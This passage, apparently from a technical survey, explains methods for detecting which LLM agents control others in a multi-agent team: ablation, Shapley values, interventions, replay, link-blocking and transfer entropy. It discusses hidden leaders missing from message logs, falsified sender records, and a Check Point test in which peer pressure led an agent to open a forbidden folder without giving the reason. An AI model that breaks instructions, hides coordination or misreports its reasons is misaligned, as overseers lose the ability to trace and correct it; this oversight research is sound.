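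The ranking of agents changed even more when a different outcome was measured. Lu and colleagues replaced each agent's model in a team of medical agents and measured both diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The ranking by effect on accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by effect on ethics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by six points. The tests used 100 diagnostic and 200 ethics questions, so the size of each change is uncertain.

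### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Running a group again takes a lot of computation, so some researchers ask a language model what would have happened. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, for debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Leave-one-out normally requires a new debate for each removal, and its token use grows with the number of rounds and the square of the number of agents. Their method instead adds one round to the original debate, in which the other agents are told to disregard one agent and answer again. Token use then grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

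Lu and colleagues tested whether a separate judge model could predict what happens when an agent is removed. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions disagreed with the results of real removals in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. A more capable judge did not help, since GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did. None of three standard ways of improving a judge, such as having it criticise and revise its answer, worked consistently across the four designs.

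The judges were better at ranking the reduced teams than at predicting their success rates. One judge reached a rank correlation of 0.80 on PlanCraft's centralised teams. Real removals are noisy too, and when the researchers repeated them, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.86. Judging every combination on PlanCraft cost about $27, compared with $705 for real removals. Judges may be useful for a first look, but they can be badly wrong. For the independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus, all four ranked the groups roughly backwards, although nearly all of those groups failed, which left little to rank.

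Imagined removal can also fail to reveal a hidden controller. An agent can disregard A's responses only if it knows which of its information came from A. If C read A's choice in a shared file that did not name its author, C would still follow it. The judges also tended to overrate orchestrators, which suggests that an agent's official role may influence them. They could therefore miss an agent that leads without such a role.

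### Why task success does not measure control

An agent can matter to the task without influencing the others, and the LiveCodeBench coder is the clearest example. Removing it lowered success by 62 points even in the independent design, where no agent directs another.

Most other work also uses the group's performance as the outcome. Xia and colleagues, whose agents trade shares, use the Sharpe ratio as $v$, which is the return above that of a risk-free investment divided by its variability. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) credits each agent according to how much better the system performs with that agent present. Performance is a reasonable outcome for someone who wants to improve a team, but a measure of control has to use the other agents' actions as the outcome.

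Cui and colleagues come closer, because they also report the accuracy of each remaining agent. In one test, four agents running on GPT-3.5 debated general-knowledge questions with one weaker agent. Removing one of the GPT-3.5 agents lowered the accuracy of the majority vote only from 65.3 to 64.9 per cent, but the weaker agent's accuracy fell from 64.4 to 33.8 per cent.

This does not show that the removed agent controlled the weaker one. The weaker agent scored almost the same, 33.3 per cent, in a separate debate that had only three GPT-3.5 agents from the start. It seems to have needed four strong agents to agree with, and removing any one of them would probably have had a similar effect.

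The mathematics also applies to outcomes other than success. Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On authority distributions in organizations*, define a "command game" for each member of an organisation, which describes the other members who can give that member orders or whose approval that member needs. They then examine when a group has complete power over someone through a chain of commands. Their model starts from known relations of authority, but an observer of AI agents has to discover them by experiment.

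Even with the right kind of outcome, the result depends on how the agent is changed and how the outcome is measured. In the five-agent example, the workers B, C, D and E each copy A's coin toss with probability 0.9. The table shows two measures of their actions after several changes to A.

| What happens to A | Average share of workers that pick 1 | Probability that two workers agree |
|---|---|---|
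| A stays | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| A leaves, and the workers toss coins | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A leaves, and the workers always pick 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Another agent that tosses a coin replaces A | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| An agent that always picks 1 replaces A | 0.9 | 0.82 |

If the workers choose at random without A, their average stays at 0.5, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that A had no influence. But agreement between two workers falls from 0.82 to 0.50, because they no longer have a common source. If the workers default to option 0 instead, agreement rises to 1, so either a rise or a fall in agreement can be a sign that A mattered.

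Replacing A with another agent that tosses a coin changes neither number, although the workers follow the new agent as closely as they followed A. A replacement that makes no difference may only show that the substitute behaves like the original. An experimenter should therefore choose a substitute that will make different decisions, and record the workers' individual choices, from which either measure can be computed.

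Ablation also cannot distinguish a controller from a relay. Suppose A's choices reach the workers only through a relay, R. Removing either one reduces agreement to 0.50, so leave-one-out scores each at 0.32 and Shapley scores each at 0.16. This happens because ablation, according to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), measures the value of an agent's presence rather than the value of the particular message it sent.

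### Redundant leaders and successors

Suppose two agents, X and Y, send a worker the same order, and either order is enough to make the worker act. Let the outcome be 1 if the worker acts and 0 otherwise. Removing either agent alone changes nothing because the other's order still arrives. Leave-one-out therefore gives both agents a score of 0, even though the worker does what they tell it.

Two agents can join in only two orders, and *Shapley-Coop* (2025) averages an agent's contribution over both. X adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, and the same is true of Y, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a Shapley value of 14/3 points and a leave-one-out score of 0.

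Real teams also contain redundant agents. In Lu and colleagues' tests on WorkBench, two agents both handled customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. With ablation, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley scores was only 0.50 in the independent design and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Leave-one-out gave most agents a score near zero because the full team could manage without any one of them.

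A Shapley value of 0.5 can also mean that X and Y are both necessary, for instance if the worker acts only when it has orders from both. Computing the leave-one-out score as well distinguishes the two cases, because it gives each agent 1 when both are necessary and 0 when either is enough. Removing agents in pairs can also check for redundancy and takes less computation than Shapley values, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 in a group of five to 719,400 in a group of 1,200.

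Succession, in which another agent takes over from the one removed, is harder to deal with. Suppose that when A disappears, B begins to toss a coin and C, D and E copy B instead. Agreement among C, D and E soon returns to 0.82. An experimenter who measured it after the group had settled would find no effect from removing A, although A had directed C, D and E in every round until then. Groups of agents can also change leaders without anyone intervening, as they did on Auber's shared canvas.

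The experimenter can look at the first rounds after the removal, before B has taken over, or remove A and B together. Shapley values cover groups that contain neither agent, so they show that someone was leading. But they give A and B 0.16 each for the agreement between C and D, even though B directed nobody while A was there. B gets this credit because a Shapley value depends on what an agent would do in groups that may never have existed. To tell a leader from its deputy, the experimenter has to change A's decisions while A remains in place.

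### How many runs it takes

Suppose the experimenters record in each run whether two workers agree. Let $p_1$ be the probability of agreement with A present and $p_2$ the probability without A. They want a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The number of runs they need in each condition is approximately

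$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a difference between 0.82 and 0.50 takes about 31 runs with A and 31 without. Detecting a difference between 0.55 and 0.50 takes about 1,560 runs in each condition, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Ablation can therefore find a strong controller in far fewer runs than it needs to confirm a weak influence.

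Leave-one-out can use the same runs of the full group for every comparison, so testing all five agents at the larger effect size would take six sets of 31 runs, or 186 runs. Shapley values would need 32 sets, or 992 runs. For a group of 1,200 agents, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, leave-one-out would take about 37,000 runs.

Even that is too few, because with 1,200 tests at the 5 per cent level, about 60 agents would appear influential by chance if none were. Dividing the 5 per cent level by the number of tests solves this but requires about 95 runs in each condition, or 114,000 in total. It would be more practical to test only agents already suspected because of other evidence.

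These figures assume that the observations are independent. In the example, each round begins with a new coin toss, so 31 rounds of one run would give as much evidence as 31 separate runs. Real agents remember what happened earlier, so counting their rounds as separate runs would overstate the evidence.

### What a misleading record does to each method

Removing an agent and observing the others doesn't use the message graph, so the result is the same for all three records of the five-agent group. Removing A lowers agreement among the others to 0.50 if they then choose at random, while removing B leaves agreement at 0.82 for C, D and E. An observer who suspected B because of record 3 could find out with 62 runs that B was probably the wrong agent.

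This works only if the experimenters remove the agent itself. If they delete its logged messages instead, they will find nothing to delete for A in record 3, and A will seem to have no influence. They also have to remove any files A left behind, since other agents may keep using them. They should measure the outcome by what the agents did, such as the orders that reached the suppliers, because an agent's report of its own actions could be false. The experimenters will also never remove an agent that is missing from their list.

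Methods that use the graph as a shortcut lose some of this protection. The Myerson value is one example. Suppose the outcome is the extra agreement between C and D, which is 0.32 if A, C and D are all present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value is 0.107 for each of these three agents and 0 for B. Lu and colleagues ignore the direction of the links when they compute Myerson values, so their method gives the correct result for records 1 and 2. In record 3, however, every link runs through B. The method therefore treats A, C and D as unable to work together without B, and it gives all four agents 0.08 even though B influences nobody.

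Padding distorts the Myerson value less than it distorts hierarchy scores, because only missing links cause errors in the Myerson value. If a record contains messages between every pair of agents, all the links are present and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

Xia and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Their trading team has three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into market outlooks, and a trader. If a subset of these agents contains no path in the workflow graph from an analyst to the trader, the method sets the subset's value to zero without running it. This reduces the number of subsets to run from 128 to 49. By also reusing earlier outputs, they cut language model calls from 448 to 73, and the values matched those from the full calculation in every case they tested.

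The shortcut was safe there because the software let information travel only along the edges of the graph. If the trader could also read the analysts' reports in a shared folder, it could trade without the outlook agents. The method would still assume it could not, and would give the outlook agents too much credit.

Some importance scores do without removal altogether and rely on the graph completely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, have each agent rate the answers it receives from others. They then pass credit backwards, from the last step of the work to the first:

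$$I_{t-1,i} = \sum_j I_{t,j}\, w_{t-1,i,j}.$$

Here $I_{t,j}$ is the credit of agent *j* at step *t*, $w_{t-1,i,j}$ is agent *j*'s rating of agent *i*'s previous answer, and the sum includes only the agents that received that answer. An agent therefore scores highly if other high-scoring agents rated it highly. These scores can work well for choosing a team. Liu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring of seven agents and raised accuracy on college mathematics questions from 40 to 65 per cent. *DRF* (2025) builds on their method and gives agents reputations.

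Both systems build their own networks, so they know who received what. An observer who applied the formula to record 3 would give all the credit for the first step to B and none to A, because the record contains no message from A for anyone to rate. A complete record would not fully solve the problem, because the ratings are also messages from the agents. A group that wanted to hide its leader could give that leader low ratings.

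## Changing one message or decision and measuring the response

An experimenter can change one message or decision and measure what the other agents do next. Every agent stays in place, so no deputy takes over, as one might if an agent were removed.

Let $h$ stand for everything that happened before the change. If the agents choose between options 0 and 1, the influence of agent *i* on agent *j* at that point is

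$$I_{ij}(h) = P(a_j = 1 \mid do(a_i = 1), h) - P(a_j = 1 \mid do(a_i = 0), h),$$

where $a_i$ is the decision of agent *i* and $a_j$ is the next action of agent *j*. This is Dahl's $M$, with probabilities that come from an intervention.

In the five-agent group, forcing A to pick 1 instead of 0 raises each worker's probability of picking 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so A has an influence of 0.8 on each of them. Forcing B's choice affects no other agent. These numbers are the same under all three message records, because the experimenter sets the decision at A itself and reads the workers' choices from the orders they place. The effect is also easy to detect. By the formula, it takes three runs for each of A's options, compared with 31 in each condition when the experimenter removes A. The formula is unreliable for numbers this small, but ten runs for each option would be plenty.

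This method can distinguish a leader from a deputy that would take over only in the leader's absence, which Shapley values cannot do. If B is A's deputy, changing each agent's decision while both are present shows an influence of 0.8 for A and zero for B.

Changing one message or decision can also identify a relay. When A's choices reach the workers through R, changing A's choice changes R's message, which changes the workers' choices. If the experimenter changes A's choice again but holds R's message at its original value, the workers do not respond. Changing R's message changes the workers' choices but not A's. Together these results show that A decides and R passes the decision on. An experimenter who changed only R's message would measure an influence of 0.8 and could easily mistake R for the leader.

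Redundant leaders remain a problem. If a worker acts on an order from either X or Y, changing one order makes no difference while the other still arrives, so the experimenter has to change both.

### Rewarding agents for influence

Agents that write text or choose among many tools have more than two options, so the experimenter has to compare the full probability distributions over their actions. One way is to use the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are the same in both cases and 1 when no action is possible in both. For A and each worker, it is 0.8.

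Another comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another. At each step, agent *k* considers the other actions it could have taken, and its reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Bigl[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde{a}^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde{a}^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde{a}^k \mid s^j) \Bigr],$$

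where $s^j$ is what agent *j* observes. The distribution on the left is what *j* does given *k*'s actual action, and the one on the right is what *j* would do on average over all the actions *k* might have taken. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the left distribution is from the right one, and it is zero when they are identical. In the five-agent group, the left distribution for a worker is 0.9 and 0.1 and the right one is 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.53 bits per worker, or 2.1 bits for all four.

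Jaques and colleagues show that, on average, this reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which is how much one action reveals about the other. The reward is therefore a risky measure of control, because it depends on how much the leader's actions vary. If A picked 1 in 99 rounds out of 100, the average would fall to 0.025 bits per worker, even though the workers would follow A as closely as before. A leader that always gave the same order would score zero. An observer can avoid this problem by giving A's options equal weight, or by using the difference in probability, which stays at 0.8.

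The reward worked well for its original purpose. Jaques and colleagues tested it in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples and do badly as a group if each acts selfishly. Groups with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more apples than groups without it. In one run of Cleanup, the agent with this reward learned to stand still except when going after an apple, so its movement signaled apples outside another agent's field of view. The agents had no message channel in this experiment, so a message graph would have contained no edges.

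In a further experiment, the agents could also send symbols to one another. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through these messages should benefit the receiver, because it learns from its own reward and can ignore useless messages. This argument depends on the receiver learning during training. An agent built on an already trained language model may first meet a misleading teammate during a task, with no chance to learn to ignore it.

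Later work extended the idea. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state, so the first agent is rewarded for changing the other's situation as well as its choice. *The Trace Is the State* uses mutual information to check whether an agent responds to the messages it receives.

### Messages that carry information and messages that have an effect

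A message can be informative without changing anything. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained agents on simple games with a communication channel and found signalling without listening. The agents' messages predicted their own next actions but affected neither the other agent nor the game. They also reviewed the measures then in use and found that most measured only signalling.

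Record 3 could easily contain messages like this. Suppose B announces its choice to the other agents just before each round. The announcements carry one bit of information about B's action and 0.32 bits about C's, because B and C both copy A and agree 82 per cent of the time. Yet replacing an announcement with its opposite would not change any agent's choice.

The 0.32 bits is the mutual information between one agent's message and another's action, which Lowe and colleagues call instantaneous coordination. It was the only measure in their review designed to detect listening. Here it gives a false positive, and they also describe a game in which it gives a false negative. In each round, the two players get a new random table of payoffs, the sender truthfully announces its move, and the receiver picks the best reply. The receiver relies on every announcement, but the best reply also depends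 on the table. Over many rounds, the receiver plays each move equally often after each announcement, so the expected mutual information is zero.

Their alternative is the causal influence of communication. For each situation, the experimenter inserts every possible message in turn, records the receiver's action probabilities, and computes the mutual information between message and action, and only then averages across situations. The result is zero for B's announcements and positive for the sender in the payoff game.

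*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes a high score on this measure as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. But the simplest version measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it would miss an agent that stores a message and acts on it later. Lowe and colleagues define an agent as listening if even one message ever changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version that accounts for the receiver's sensitivity. Control requires more than listening, so an observer has to report how large the effect is.

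### Restarting a run from its record

In a running system, an experimenter can try only one version of a message before the moment passes. Paired replay solves this by restarting the run from the same recorded point with a different message. *The Trace Is the State* explains when this is legitimate for agents that communicate in text. If the record contains everything that later agents will read, the software can rebuild their prompts exactly. Formally, for any replacement message $a$ at decision $u$,

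$$P(Y \mid do(a_u = a), \tau_{<u}) = P(Y \mid do(a_u = a), S_u),$$

where $\tau_{<u}$ is the record up to that decision, $S_u$ is the complete state of the system and $Y$ is everything that happens afterwards. Knowing the full state would then add nothing to the record.

C3, the paper's method, has the agent write several alternative messages at the chosen point. C3 then continues the run several times from each message and compares that message's average final reward with the average for the others. Since the same agent writes all the alternatives, later agents read the kind of message they would normally get.

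An ablated agent sends an empty message, which later agents may never see in normal operation. A proposition in the paper limits how much this can matter. Consider what a later agent reads when the first agent is present and when it is ablated. If messages are passed on word for word, the total variation distance between these two cases is at least the probability that the first agent sends something other than an empty message, which is usually close to 1. The resulting bias is at most

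$$|\text{bias}| \le (V_{max} - V_{min}) \times TV,$$

where $TV$ is that distance and $V_{max}$ and $V_{min}$ are the highest and lowest expected rewards, depending on what the later agent reads. Running more tests reduces the noise but leaves the bias as it is.

The five-agent group illustrates the bias. Suppose the outcome is 1 if B picks 1 and 0 otherwise, and B defaults to option 0 when it receives no message. The expected outcome is 0.9 after A picks 1, 0.1 after A picks 0, and 0.5 on average.

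| Comparison | Credit when A picks 1 | Credit when A picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| With A's average choice | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| With A's absence | +0.9 | +0.1 |

Ablation adds 0.5 to both credits, so the gap between A's two choices stays at 0.8. It therefore doesn't affect comparisons of one agent's messages at one point. It can distort comparisons between agents, because each agent's credit shifts by a different amount.

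The experimenters also measured the bias in practice, using a chain of three agents solving mathematics problems. They replaced the first agent's message with an empty one at 150 points. At 52 of these points, the agent's message strongly affected the final answer and the alternatives differed in value. The bias at those 52 points averaged +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Some of this is noise, since each success rate with the agent present came from 16 runs. Even so, ablation seems to be a poor way to measure the effect of a single message, although its errors largely cancelled over many messages.

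C3 did better at judging individual messages. In a team of two, one agent wrote a plan and the other wrote the solution. At each point, C3 continued each of four alternative plans four times, then ranked the plans. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference that used 16 fresh continuations per plan. Two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve. A model trained on the same data to predict each plan's value reached only 0.29. When C3 was used to train the team, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems was 82.8 per cent, against 74.5 per cent for the stronger of two rival methods.

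The rankings were much less consistent for longer chains. The experimenters split the continuations into two halves and compared how the first agent's messages ranked in each. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise in each average roughly doubled from the shortest chain to the longest, but the correlation fell mainly because the real differences between messages almost vanished. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restated the problem, and nine others worked on it afterwards.

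The final reward is a weak signal of one agent's influence on another, because other agents can correct or dilute the effect before the task ends. The next action of each agent that reads the message is a better measure of who directs whom. The same replays can supply both the final reward and these next actions.

C3 draws fresh randomness for every continuation. Reusing the original random draws, where possible, reveals more and can distinguish the two versions of worker B that behave identically in every experiment with fresh draws. When the experimenter reverses A's choice and keeps B's draw, the version that either copies A or does the opposite always changes its choice, while the version that compares its draw with a threshold changes its choice in only 80 per cent of rounds. Matching runs exactly in this way is harder with language models, because a changed prompt changes the probabilities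 of every later word, and the same random numbers can soon produce quite different text.

### When the record is not the whole state

A replay is exact only if the record includes every tool result, memory entry and routing decision that affects what follows. The experimenter can redraw a truly random component, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else outside the record affects the continuation, the replay is not guaranteed to be exact. *The Trace Is the State* recommends assuming that such an influence exists unless someone can show otherwise. The outside world is a common one, because restoring the text of a conversation does not cancel an order that an agent has already placed.

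Record 3 fails this test because it contains none of A's choices, so the workers in a replay have nothing from A to copy. The experimenter has no message from A to change, and changing B's messages has no effect. The replay, which omits A, would suggest that the group has no leader, although forcing A's decision in the live system gives an influence of 0.8.

A false record of who sent a message can lead an experimenter to identify the wrong leader. Suppose someone has put B's name on A's messages, and the workers follow any instruction in their prompts regardless of its sender. Changing one of these messages in a replay moves each worker by 0.8. The replay measures the message's effect correctly, but the experimenter credits that influence to B because the record names B as the sender.

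One way to check a replay is to run it without changing anything and compare it with the original. If the workers toss coins when they hear nothing from A, two of them will agree in 50 per cent of replayed rounds, compared with 82 per cent of the original rounds. About 31 rounds of each are enough to detect this difference. Looking at one worker at a time would not reveal it, because each worker picks each option half the time in both cases. A mismatch shows that the replay differs from the original system, but a match is weaker evidence that they are the same, because the missing information may matter only in situations that the check did not include.

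### Two senders and one receiver

Even with a complete record, averaging can hide a strong influence. Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin to decide which of two suppliers to recommend, and D asks a human to review the order if their recommendations differ.

| A | B | D asks for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

If the experimenter forces A to recommend 1 and lets B toss its coin, D asks for a review half the time. If the experimenter forces A to recommend 0 instead, D still asks half the time, so A's measured effect is zero. B's is also zero. By this test, neither agent influences D, even though D responds only to A and B.

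Paired replay holds B's recommendation at its recorded value and changes only A's. D's decision flips every time. The influence is +1 when B has recommended 0 and −1 when B has recommended 1, so averaging the signed values would again give a misleading zero. The experimenter has to average the absolute values instead. The same cancellation can cause transfer entropy, which is calculated from observed behaviour alone, to miss the influence of both senders.

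Taking the size of each difference before averaging also prevents noise from cancelling. If D ignored both agents and tossed a coin, two independent replays would differ half the time. The experimenter should therefore subtract the rate at which unchanged replays differ, or estimate probabilities from many runs. Estimates of mutual information have a similar bias, which *The Trace Is the State* gives as approximately $(n-1)/(2C)$ for a yes-or-no outcome, where $n$ is the number of alternative messages and $C$ is the total number of runs. With four alternatives and four runs of each, a message with no influence would score about 0.09 nats, or 0.14 bits.

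A may be unable to get what it wants from D even if its influence is 1 in every replay. If A cannot see B's recommendation, it can reverse D's decision but doesn't know in which direction. If A sees B's recommendation before making its own, it can decide whether a human reviews the order. The experimenter therefore needs to know what A knew at the time, as well as how D responded.

### Blocking a link

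Another approach tests the edges of the message graph one at a time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, block the message from one agent to another, leave all the other links open and run the system again. If $Q(x, G)$ is the score on task $x$ with the full graph $G$, the contribution of link $e$ is

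$$\Delta_e = Q(x, G) - Q(x, G^{-e}),$$

where $G^{-e}$ is the graph without that link. They combine this with a smaller term for how much blocking the link makes the final answers vary. Their system, E2-Explainer, then learns to predict which links and agents a group can do without.

The results support the suspicion that many links in a message graph have little influence. On graphs from one design program, removing 75 per cent of the links left average accuracy on six benchmarks at 90.1 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for the full graphs. Removing a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents cut token use by 20 to 26 per cent across four design programs, and average accuracy was slightly higher in each case.

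Individual link scores are noisy, however. Li and colleagues ran each version five times without matching the random draws, and they counted negative contributions as zero. On a task that the group solves half the time, a useless link would score about 0.12 on average by chance. Training on 40 questions per benchmark should remove some of this noise. When they trained the system without the task scores, accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark fell from 79.7 to 75.8 per cent. The link scores were therefore probably useful, but a difference of about six questions out of 153 is not strong evidence.

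Blocking links distinguishes the four real instructions in record 2 from the four idle replies that pad it. Blocking A's message to a worker lowers that worker's agreement with the others from 0.82 to 0.50, assuming the worker then chooses at random, while blocking a reply to A changes nothing. As with whole-agent ablation, the result depends on what the worker does when it receives no message, so replacing the message with its opposite is a cleaner test.

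The method fails on Record 3 because an experimenter can block only recorded links. Blocking each of B's four links has no effect, and A has none to block. E2-Explainer has the same limitation, since it never adds a link to the graph it receives. Still, if the workers agree far more often than chance and none of the recorded messages makes any difference, the experimenter can conclude that something outside the record is coordinating them.

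### Changing an input in a fitted model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, avoid rerunning the agents. They group the steps of past runs into stages, convert the text of each stage into numbers, and fit a set of linear equations:

$$x_k = F_k x_{k-1} + B_k u_k + \text{noise}, \qquad y_k = C_k x_k + \text{noise}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the information that enters stage $k$, $x_k$ is a hidden state that carries over from stage to stage, and $y_k$ is a measurement of the stage's output. $F_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ are tables of coefficients. To score an input, they set $u_k$ to zero in the fitted equations. The predicted change at a later stage $\ell$ is

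$$\hat{y}_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell^{-k} = C_\ell F_\ell F_{\ell-1} \cdots F_{k+1} B_k u_k,$$

and its length is the influence score.

They applied this to Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents. For stages where a run went wrong, inputs from one, two, three and four stages earlier had average influences of 0.40, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.13. This suggests that most influence is short-lived, though the equations may cause some of the decline. An early input can reach a later stage only through repeated multiplication by the $F$ tables, which shrinks its effect if the tables' coefficients are small.

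These scores describe the fitted model, so they describe the agents only as accurately as the model does. A linear model would miss the influence of A and B completely, because neither sender's recommendation alone is correlated with D's decision. It could also give B a positive score for influence on C when B has none. This would happen if B and C both copied A, with C doing so one round later than B, and the log contained B's choices but not A's, because the model would then use B's choices to predict C's. Once someone has fitted the equations, computing the scores takes almost no computation, so they are a reasonable way to choose which messages to test in real replays.

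### Influence that an agent does not report

An agent's own account of its decisions is no substitute for these tests. Check Point, which sells AI security products, tested this in 2026, as its research engineer Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent built on an unnamed frontier model had to complete a financial report that required a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could obey only by saying that it could not continue and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The experimenters had scripted all the teammates' messages, so they could change one feature at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

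The table shows how often the agent opened the folder. Influence is the difference in probability from the baseline of the same series.

| What the teammates did | Baseline | Violations | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% | −0.22 |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 33% | 9% | −0.24 |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% | −0.16 |
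| One teammate promised to obey, then opened the folder | 33% | 48% | +0.15 |
| Four teammates did so | 44% | 74% | +0.30 |
| Eight teammates did so | 44% | 98% | +0.54 |

The messages worded most strongly to persuade the agent had the opposite effect, as the father's request did in Dahl's example. The most influential messages only reported what the teammates had done. An observer who searched the record for orders would have picked out the wrong messages.

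In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, and about 90 per cent of the time it gave no explanation. Agents do sometimes mention their peers, as one did in a message that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face incident. But an agent's failure to mention its peers is poor evidence that they didn't influence it.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Check Point adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, when a small influence can change the result most. An agent that almost always obeyed might respond much less. Check Point also ends the article by recommending its own product, and doesn't name the model or give the exact number of runs per condition. Still, the main comparison varied only the number of reversals, and a rise from 44 to 98 per cent over hundreds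 of runs is far too large to be chance.

The experiment measured the combined influence of several scripted teammates. In a real group, the eight teammates that reversed might have been copying one agent. To find that agent, an experimenter would have to change its decision at the start and let all its teammates respond before measuring what the last one does.

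## Transfer entropy from observed behaviour

Transfer entropy is a way to look for influence between agents using only a log of their actions. It measures how much one agent's past improves the prediction of another agent's next action, beyond what can be predicted from the second agent's own past. This is useful when an observer can't rerun the agents or change what they do. For example, the agents may belong to another company, or the run may be over.

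The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If an action $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.469 bits, and an action that never varies has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the further drop in that uncertainty when the same person also learns $Y$.

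Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy because ordinary mutual information has no direction, and because two systems may share information merely through a common history. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, gives its simplest form. For agents *i* and *j*, with $a_{i,t}$ as the action of *i* in round *t*, it is

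$$T_{i \to j} = H(a_{j,t+1} \mid a_{j,t}) - H(a_{j,t+1} \mid a_{j,t},\, a_{i,t}).$$

This equals $I(a_{j,t+1};\, a_{i,t} \mid a_{j,t})$, the information that *i*'s last action gives about *j*'s next one when *j*'s last action is already known.

In the five-agent group, B's last choice doesn't help predict its next one, because A tosses a new coin every round. The first term is therefore 1 bit. A's last choice predicts B's next choice with probability 0.9, so the second term is 0.469 bits and the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.531 bits. The transfer entropy from A to each of the other workers is the same, and from any worker to A it is zero. It is also zero from B to C, although they agree in 82 per cent of rounds, because B's last choice depends on an earlier coin toss than C's next choice does.

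These scores are the same under all three message records because the observer computes them only from the orders that reach the suppliers. This is an advantage over the hierarchy scores, and the observer does not need to intervene.

However, transfer entropy falls proportionally faster than influence. If A's influence on each worker fell by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, the transfer entropy would fall from 0.531 to 0.119 bits. At an influence of 0.1, it would be 0.007 bits. Schreiber found a similar pattern in a simulated row of 100 units, each of which responded only to its neighbour on one side. When the connection between units was weak, transfer entropy grew with the square of the connection's strength. Transfer entropy in the opposite direction was consistent with zero.

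### From a log to a number

The observer must first sort the agents' actions into categories. This is easy when the agents choose between two suppliers. For agents that write code or browse the web, the category might be the tool an agent called, the file it edited or whether it approved a request. The categories determine which kinds of influence the score can detect. If A decides which supplier B uses, but the observer records only whether B placed an order, the score will not reflect A's influence. Numerical actions have to be divided into ranges. Schreiber suggests either keeping the same resolution throughout a study or examining how the score changes with the resolution.

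The next choice is how many past actions to include. In the example, an observer who used only A's choice from two rounds earlier would get zero. Including several past actions avoids this and reduces the risk of crediting the sender with what the receiver's own past would have predicted. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends, in principle, conditioning on the receiver's entire past. But *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) warns that long histories are impractical because the data requirements grow so fast with length. The observer has to estimate the probabilities of 8 combinations with two options and one past action from each agent, but 100,000 with ten tools and two past actions from each.

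Too few observations per combination make the score too high, because chance patterns look like predictability. Suppose two unrelated agents choose at random between two options for 1,000 rounds. The estimated transfer entropy between them averages a negligible 0.0014 bits or so. If they choose among ten tools instead, it averages about 0.7 bits, more than A's real score. Statistical corrections can remove only some of this bias.

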